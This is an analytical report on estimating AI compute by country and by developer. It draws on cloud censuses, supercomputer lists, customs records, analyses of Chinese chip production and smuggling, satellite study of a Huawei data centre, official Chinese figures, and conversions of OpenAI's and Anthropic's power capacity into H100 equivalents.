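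Chips in the same tier can also differ widely in speed. A B300 has about seven times the 8-bit speed of an A100, but both are in tier 1. A country can therefore have "training-grade" chips that nobody would now choose for training a leading model. The classification also has at least one mistake, because it lists Google's TPU v3 in both tier 1 and tier 2.

The newest data cover Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. Until it does, a country where only Huawei rents out AI chips will seem to have none. Without Oracle, the data miss the Stargate campus in Abilene. Adding Oracle might not fix this, because a provider has no reason to advertise chips it has already promised to a single customer. The new figures count zones instead of regions, so they are not comparable with those of 2023, as one region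 can contain several zones.

The 2023 census excludes all public and private systems outside the cloud. It recorded one cloud region and no AI chips in Finland, which put the country in the Compute Desert. But Finland has LUMI, a supercomputer that belongs to a European public partnership and has 11,912 AMD GPUs.

The method works well for a narrower question. A ministry can use it to find out whether a local company or university could rent a training chip without sending its data abroad, and from which provider. It is cheap, and anyone with an ordinary customer account can repeat it.

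### Counting known supercomputers

Lists of individual systems do include quantities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. Each had to be on a single campus and, when it opened, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The team used automated Google searches, company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models, then looked up the number and type of chips by hand. For the country comparison, they also included older systems but removed planned, doubtful and possibly duplicate ones, which left 470 of 825 entries.

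In March 2025, the systems in the United States had 850,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), those in China 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%.

The choice of unit alone changes the American lead over China from fivefold in 16-bit speed (75% against 15%) to nearly eightfold in H100e (850,000 against 110,000). Chips without an 8-bit mode count for less in H100e, because the researchers divide their 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. China's systems probably contained more of these chips.

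Because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, Pilz and colleagues suggest that each country's true capacity is probably 5–10 times what the dataset records, which would give the European Union 250,000 to 500,000 H100e. This estimate is reasonable only if coverage is similar across countries, and coverage varies widely across companies. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's estimated capacity, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs.

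Owners who publicise their systems are overrepresented in the dataset. Governments usually announce their supercomputers, while companies may keep theirs secret or mention only the biggest. For example, two countries might each have 20,000 H100e, one entirely in publicly owned systems and the other entirely in privately owned ones. If the researchers found half of the public capacity and a tenth of the private capacity, the dataset would include 10,000 H100e for the first country and 2,000 for the second.

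Small totals are also sensitive to missing systems. Finding one more system with 20,000 H100e would raise the European figure by 40% but the American figure by only 2%. The researchers checked their country shares against other data and consider them robust. That seems right for the United States, where Epoch AI's estimate from customs records, 72%, is very close to theirs. For a country with two or three known systems, the dataset is more useful as a list of sites than as an estimate of national capacity. The dataset also stops in March 2025, before manufacturers had sold most of the AI chips now in use.

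### What customs records add

Customs records can include hardware in small or secret sites, because imported servers must cross a border before they are installed. The records also include dollar values. However, customs offices classify goods using international codes that were not designed to identify AI hardware. Heading 8471 covers computers, including both AI servers and ordinary laptops. Code 8542.31 covers processors, from AI chips to the controllers in washing machines. Many countries add finer subdivisions, but these differ between countries.

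Taiwanese companies assemble many of the world's AI servers, so Taiwan's export figures are a natural place to look. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. An analyst could convert this into computing capacity as follows:

H100e = import value × AI share × H100e per chip ÷ server price per chip

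The server price per chip is the price of a chip plus its share of the rest of the machine, for which 38% is a reasonable guess. If the March shipments were all GB200 servers, at about $52,000 per chip, Malaysia received about 90,000 H100e that month. If only half of the value was AI servers and those had Hopper chips, at about $36,000 per chip, it received 26,000 H100e. Customs data alone are not enough to determine which estimate is closer, although most of the trade appears to have been new, given the very low figure for 2023.

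The figures also don't show whether the servers stayed in Malaysia. Subtracting exports from imports gives the amount that stayed only if the exports were recorded. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Subtracting Malaysia's recorded exports would therefore count $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia, although China recorded them as imports. If they were all Hopper servers, that is 80,000 to 90,000 H100e.

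Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. US rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so exporters have a motive to disguise shipments, and Chinese importers may not. But part of the mismatch could arise without smuggling, because importing countries usually record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where it is going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's records as an export to Hong Kong.

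Better monitoring may improve the records. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

Individual shipment records are more informative than national totals because they can identify the companies involved. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that news reports call the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Even a perfect record of where its servers went would not settle which country's compute total should include them.

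Trade statistics omit chips that never cross a border, so Epoch AI's customs-based estimates also have to include chips made in China for its own use. This approach is the most promising of the three for comparing large countries. It is much weaker for transit hubs such as Malaysia and Singapore, where a small error in re-exports can be large compared with the number of chips that stay.

### Four meanings of "a country's compute"

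Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of "compute sovereignty": how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A fourth measure could be how much compute a country's residents can use, wherever it is located.

The choice makes a large difference for the United Kingdom, which hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). The amounts in the table are these shares multiplied by the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

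| Definition | The United Kingdom's AI compute |
| --- | --- |
| Location | About 4% of the world total, or 800,000 H100e |
| Domestic ownership or control | About 0.1%, or 20,000 H100e |
| Domestic chip makers | Close to zero |
| Access by residents | Unknown, but it includes whatever British customers rent abroad |

A minister could truthfully call Britain a significant AI power or almost entirely dependent on others. The first claim would matter to someone planning the electricity grid, while the second would matter more to someone worried that a foreign government might order its companies to cut Britain off.

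For the United States, changing the definition has the opposite effect. Only 26 of the 132 AI cloud regions in the later Oxford census (20%) are in the United States, but US companies run 87 (66%), so at least 61 of those are abroad. Chinese companies run 39 regions, although only 22 of the 132 are in China. The European Union has 27 regions, but European companies run only six worldwide, so non-European companies run at least 21 of the EU's regions.

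Counting by chip maker favours the United States even more, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon designed the chips behind most of the world's AI compute. Taiwan would be far ahead of every other country if "chip maker" meant the company that fabricates the chip, which is nearly always TSMC. Yet in the 2023 cloud census, Taiwan had only one cloud region with AI chips, and that region offered only V100s.

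Access is the hardest of the four to measure. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home (as cited in Fortune, 2025). Those servers counted toward Malaysia's total by location and, while the engineers were using them, toward China's by use. Renting chips abroad this way is generally legal under US export rules, with some restrictions, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimate of chips smuggled into China.

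Countries with no AI chips of their own can also get access to compute by renting it abroad. The Decoder mentions start-ups in Kenya that work at night because renting foreign capacity is cheaper then. No public source totals these rentals by the customer's country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and does not try to locate the chips. Cloud providers could calculate the totals from their billing records, though a foreign customer that rents through a local subsidiary would still be hard to identify.

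Governments' focus has been shifting from where computing infrastructure is located to who controls it. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many now demand full operational control over cloud services, and that some want majority local ownership. Hawkins and colleagues give their highest rating to countries where a domestic company operates a data centre on domestic soil. In their census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that standard. The census leaves out small local providers, so more countries probably qualify, though the additional compute may be modest.

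### Why location does not settle control

Lehdonvirta and colleagues focus on where AI chips are located because a state can enforce its rules most easily on physical things within its borders. A country that hosts chips could, for instance, require an audit before anyone trains a model on them. They acknowledge that the provider's home country matters too but leave that for later research.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes up this second point. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals abroad, including companies. An American company that runs a data centre in France is therefore subject to both French and American law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of a claim over nationals, since it allows American authorities to demand data from US companies wherever the data are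 stored.

The researchers searched for data centre projects in 193 countries to find out how often the two claims overlap. They used an AI search tool to find sources, checked the entries by hand, and found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

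US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, US companies' share of investment was 56%. Confirmed domestic operators accounted for only 11% of total investment, so a government that subsidises a local data centre may well be adding to the compute that a foreign state can reach.

The researchers then estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over:

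US legal reach = US share by location + share elsewhere × share of that run by US companies

With 54% of capacity in the United States, this gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or 76%. For AI data centres, replacing the 48% with 56% raises the result to 80%.

The 54% comes from a count of very large data centres of all kinds, so it is probably too low for AI. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of 72% is a better starting point. But assuming that US companies run half of the AI compute in China, which has about 10% of the world total, makes little sense. If they run none of it, and 56% of the 18% in other countries, they run 82% of the world total. Changing the 56% would have little effect on this result, because so much AI compute is in the United States.

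For any other country, the operator share matters far more, but the evidence on it is thin. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. Some of those projects were still at the planning stage, some may never open, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024. Investment is also an imperfect measure because land and labour cost more in some countries than in others.

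Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control. Control depends on whether the state can enforce the claim, whether the company cooperates and what agreements exist with the other government. The host government can send in the police or cut off the electricity, but the operator can lock everyone out remotely because cloud companies manage their machines through central software. A host government that seized the building might therefore still be unable to run a model in it. Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers who briefed the British Parliament, warned that servers in the United Kingdom could become unusable if the companies or their governments restricted access.

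Estimating this kind of dependence requires knowing who operates each site, which customs records and chip counts can't show. Governments can ask for this information directly. Norway, for example, already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

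## Estimating China's AI compute from partial records

China probably has more AI compute than any country except the United States, but no full count is public. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so some chips reach the country illegally, and their owners have reason to hide them. Most Chinese chip designers publish little about their sales. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which counts of hardware in China don't include.

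An estimate therefore has to add up several parts, each based on different evidence. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Huawei, Cambricon and smuggled chips. The other figures come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| Part | H100e around the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
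| Huawei | 710,000 | 130,000–240,000 for 2024, 450,000–620,000 for 2025 |
| Cambricon | 35,000 | None published |
| Other Chinese makers | 160,000 | None published separately |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The chips in China add up to about 2.0 million H100e, a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide. Rented capacity raises the total to about 3.1 million. ChinaTalk's own total is lower, at 2.8 million, mainly because it estimates fewer smuggled chips.

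ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million for its total. Those limits almost exactly match the sums of the lower and upper limits for its four main parts. Adding the limits is correct only if all the errors go in the same direction, so the interval is probably too wide for the assumptions behind it. In a companion article, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies need and also arrived at 2.8 million. Corvino calls this method the less precise of the two and warns that both results could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

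### Legal imports

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's AI compute because Nvidia designed special chips for China each time US export rules changed. The A800 and H800 had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100. The later H20 was much slower at computing.

| Chip | Period of legal sales to China | Estimated number | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
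| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100e. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share. The total excludes the H200 because ChinaTalk could not confirm any of the orders for that chip, which the US government decided to allow in December 2025.

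Even a chip designed for China, such as Nvidia's H20, may be sold elsewhere. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China in the quarter to July 2025 but sold about $650 million worth outside the country, or about 57,000 chips at Epoch AI's middle price.

The H20 also shows how much the choice of unit matters. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it has fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the estimate of legal imports from 460,000 to about 1.7 million H100e.

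### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei does not publish its chip sales, so Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates. For 2024, most sources put production of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000 chips, although the Financial Times reported 200,000. Epoch AI uses 400,000, plus 50,000 of the newer 910C.

Analysts disagree more about 2025, mostly about the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. SemiAnalysis's total is only 15% higher but represents about 43% more computing capacity, because a 910C counts as roughly 0.77 H100e and a 910B as 0.34. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and assumes 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs.

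The US Commerce Department gave a figure of just 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025. Epoch AI suggests this may include only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

Memory now limits Huawei's production, so Epoch AI estimates 2026 output from the number of chips Huawei could make with each source of memory. Huawei could make 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory that Chinese factories produce in quantity, and 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory would be enough for about 510,000 more. The total of 1.5 million matches the number the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship. It equals about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia.

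For Cambricon, a much smaller designer listed in Shanghai, Epoch AI can work from an annual report. The company sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, including some small, cheap chips for use outside data centres. Epoch AI divided the 2024 revenue from these small chips by an estimate of their number to get an average price of 471 yuan. At that price, the 2025 revenue from small chips implies sales of about 7,200 of them. Subtracting these leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, compared with about 25,000 in 2024.

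An error in that subtraction would hardly matter, because the small chips are a minor share of the total. Uncertainty about the speed of the Siyuan 590 matters more. Epoch AI uses a reported 8-bit speed that makes one chip equal to 0.26 H100e. Doubling the 16-bit speed on a slide attributed to a Cambricon co-founder would give 0.35, about a third more. Even then, Cambricon's chips would add only about 47,000 H100e to China's total.

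### Chips diverted despite export controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e. It combines evidence about chips leaving legitimate supply chains with evidence about chips on sale in China.

For the first, Epoch AI listed allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up 89% of that, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other concerning Megaspeed, the Singapore company that C4ADS also investigated. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the value alleged in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips allegedly missing at Megaspeed. It also assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate.

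The next step corrects for cases that nobody reported:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ share detected

With middle values for the two big cases, the alleged total falls to about 190,000 H100e, and the 80% accuracy rate reduces it to about 153,000. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that journalists and investigators detect 25% of smuggled chips, which gives about 610,000. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation of this evidence has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone could account for nearly the whole range.

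There is no direct evidence for that rate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are 25% and 33%. It chose a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives the range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote.

The second kind of evidence comes from journalists who contacted sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then allows for buyers who do not use these sellers. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. If 82% of smuggled chips went through such sellers, the total would be about 146,000. Epoch AI's ranges are very wide, with 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for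 the two years combined, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI runs both calculations as Monte Carlo simulations and averages the results, giving more weight to the evidence from indictments and investigations. The combined median is still closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, because a few very high results pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Some of the chips on sale in China may be the same ones that appear in the indictments, so the two kinds of evidence may not be independent, and the narrower interval may not be fully justified.

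Other estimates are similar but share some of the same assumptions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and arrived at 452,000 H100e for both years, while Epoch AI took much of its seller model from CNAS. A single case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro allegations became public.

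### Capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity is the largest part of the total and is supported by the weakest evidence. ChinaTalk added up capacity ranges for known data centres that serve Chinese companies, especially in Southeast Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would answer.

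*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, projects that the data centre capacity large Chinese cloud companies lease abroad will double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That implies about 2 GW in 2026, enough to power roughly 2 million H100e at 1 kW each. ChinaTalk's figure is therefore plausible, but some of the leased space may be empty or used for other work. The 4 GW excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

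Distance to a data centre matters less for training than for inference, as the experts interviewed for the Oxford cloud census pointed out. ChinaTalk therefore seems wrong to doubt that this capacity is useful for large training runs on the grounds that data take longer to travel to and from China. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

Some chips are hard to classify as either smuggled or rented capacity. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 count as smuggled if they went to China, or as rented if they are still in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies use them. Counting them in both categories would add more than 100,000 H100e to the total.

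This part of the estimate could soon be out of date. On November 16, 2026, the US government banned Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they are not allowed to buy, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Analysts can use satellite images to check parts of this account. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's documents describe servers there that link many chips to train and run large models, which suggests that much of the campus is for AI.

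The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment. Epoch AI's cooling model estimates their combined IT power at 286 MW.

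Three of the four buildings seem to be running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning when the satellite took the picture. For the fourth building, a local government announcement reported a completion filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds three months for installing servers, which puts the estimated opening in late December.

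The 286 MW is a maximum. About 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger development area are reportedly occupied, and Epoch AI applies that rate to Huawei's buildings, which lowers the estimate for the four buildings to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW is running. Huawei's own occupancy could be quite different. If its racks were full, the three running buildings would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

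Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100e (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Those 910Cs would be about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had available by August 2026, which is high for one site but possible.

Horinger has about 7% of the AI compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even at the top of the interval, it would have only about 12%. Horinger also needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, compared with 0.8 at Abilene.

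Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Yet Horinger has only about 4% of the 2.0 million H100e estimated to be in China. The rest must be spread over many sites, so it would take a long time to reach a national total by adding up satellite estimates.

National power figures do not give a reliable estimate of AI compute. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 GW of data centre capacity in China and report that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. At Horinger's efficiency, 24 GW could power over 11 million H100e. That is several times any plausible number of AI chips in the country, so most of the capacity must be for other computing or be unused.

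### Official Chinese figures

Chinese authorities publish totals for "intelligent computing power", roughly the country's AI compute, in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. Most of the recent figures are for operations on 16-bit numbers (FP16). An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed, so one EFLOPS in FP16 equals about 1,010 H100 equivalents (H100e).

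| Date | Official figure | Number format | H100e if FP16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | FP16 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | FP16 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | Not stated | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | FP16 | 2.21 million |

The first figure comes from Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the December figure as 1.59 million PFLOPS without a number format, and Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site, specifies FP16. The March figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua (2026) reports the latest total and a 177% rise in a year. That rise matches the June 2025 figure, so the series probably uses FP16 throughout.

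Other official figures use different units. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's national target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS in 32-bit numbers (FP32). Comparing this with the 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year would wrongly suggest that China had reached five times its target. No fixed conversion rate exists because the ratio between 16-bit and 32-bit speed depends on the chip. It is 16 to 1 for Nvidia's A100 and much lower for many ordinary processors.

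Published totals also differ in scope. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, reports 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power for the whole country and, in the same passage, 215.5 EFLOPS of total computing power for eight national data centre hubs. The second figure also includes ordinary computing and has its own footnote, so dividing it by the first would not give the hubs' share. Cities publish totals too. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, has passed 125,000 "P", apparently PFLOPS, 96% of it intelligent computing. If the intelligent computing portion is measured in FP16, it equals about 121,000 H100e.

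The official total for the end of 2025 is about 20% below the 2.0 million H100e we get by adding up the parts. The gap may be due to smuggled chips that owners didn't report and chips that weren't running yet. The two figures are close enough to suggest that both have the right order of magnitude.

The growth rate is harder to explain. The official total rose by about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, Cambricon and smuggled chips add up to only about 1.04 million for the whole year. Chips bought earlier may have started running in those months, or the authorities may have begun to count more sites. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the authorities have not published a list of the sites or chips behind the total.

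### How the estimates have figured in the export-control debate

Estimates of China's compute were central to the debate over selling the H200 to China. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 exports would reduce that advantage to at most 6.7 times, and to little more than parity in the most extreme scenario. Shortly after publication, Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow the sales.

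Nvidia marketed its newer Blackwell chips as up to 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP replied that this compared Blackwell's best case with the H200's worst. It estimated that, per dollar, the two perform about equally on many inference tasks, and that Blackwell is up to five times better on the tasks that suit it best. That upper figure now looks too low for AI agents, because Li's index rates a GB300 as equal to about 25 H100s for such work, and a GB300 costs less than twice as much as a Hopper chip.

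The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* also argued against H200 exports. It estimated that three million of the chips would give China more AI compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double the 2.0 million H100e already in the country. The article argued that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's newer figures do not support this, though Huawei is still far behind. If Nvidia tripled its 2026 output, Huawei would need about 65 times its 2025 output to reach half of that.

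A Huawei executive said Chinese chips had largely overcome the US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. Epoch AI's production estimates make that hard to believe for China's total computing capacity, although some Chinese companies may have enough chips for their own needs.

Smuggling became the main issue in late 2026. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was improving its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief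 Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

The testimony supports the view that smuggling is real but does not establish its scale. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and that Huang answered evasively. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia.

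In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), committee chairman Tim Scott also raised reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e excludes such remote use, so it is not the total compute that China obtains despite the controls. Remote use may be the larger part of that total.

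McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. For Megaspeed alone, that could replace Epoch AI's assumed range of zero to 50,000 smuggled chips with a count. The November rules may also help with future shipments, because they require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The applications should give US officials figures that outside researchers have had to guess.

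## Estimating how much compute each AI developer uses

A list of chip owners is a poor guide to who develops AI with those chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, share them with advertising, content recommendation and, at Google, cloud customers.

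Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 9, 2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers use. One of them is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The table gives the medians and intervals from Epoch AI's methodology.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
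| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a judgement about DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a judgement about the laboratory's share |
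| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company filings and known data centres |

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all the company's compute was at two sites in Memphis, and SpaceX, now a listed company, has published details of both.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to computing capacity:

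H100e = IT power × H100e per megawatt

The second factor depends on the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and rents them for several years at a time. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled those Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier. On that assumption, OpenAI had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells by the end of 2025. Including its share of other IT equipment, a Hopper needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. One megawatt can power about 350 Hoppers and 236 Blackwells together, which is equivalent to 945 H100e.

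Epoch AI adjusts the disclosed 1,900 MW to 1,950 MW because it thinks the true figure is slightly more likely to be higher. Multiplying by 945 H100e per MW gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's median is lower, at 1.74 million, probably because its full model also includes older A100s, which do less computing per watt.

The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix. OpenAI added about 1.3 GW in 2025, enough for 0.9 million H100e if all the new chips were Hoppers and 1.6 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's undercount of Blackwell sales has little effect, because using Nvidia's own totals for both generations would raise the estimate by only about 3%.

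A bigger risk is that the 1.9 GW might mean the power used by whole facilities. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it means IT power only. If it means facility power, OpenAI had between 1.0 and 1.6 million H100e, depending on the PUE.

A separate model starts from what OpenAI paid:

H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, the annual rate would have reached about $24 billion by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model of this spending gives a median estimate of 1.64 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. An August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey found prices equivalent to $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour on long contracts, at which the same spending would rent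 1.7 to 2.1 million H100e.

The two medians are only 6% apart, but some of that agreement is luck. For the end of 2024, the spending model gives 506,000 H100e, a third more than the power model. The methods are also not fully independent, because one of Epoch AI's reasons for interpreting 1.9 GW as IT power was that this interpretation agreed better with the spending model.

### Anthropic and its rival's memo

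The main evidence on Anthropic's compute is OpenAI's memo to its own investors, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its lead look large, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of this power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs accounted for the rest, at 977. The average is 865, which gives 1.19 million H100e. An error in the Trainium2 share would change the estimate only slightly, since raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the median from 1.30 to 1.11 million H100e.

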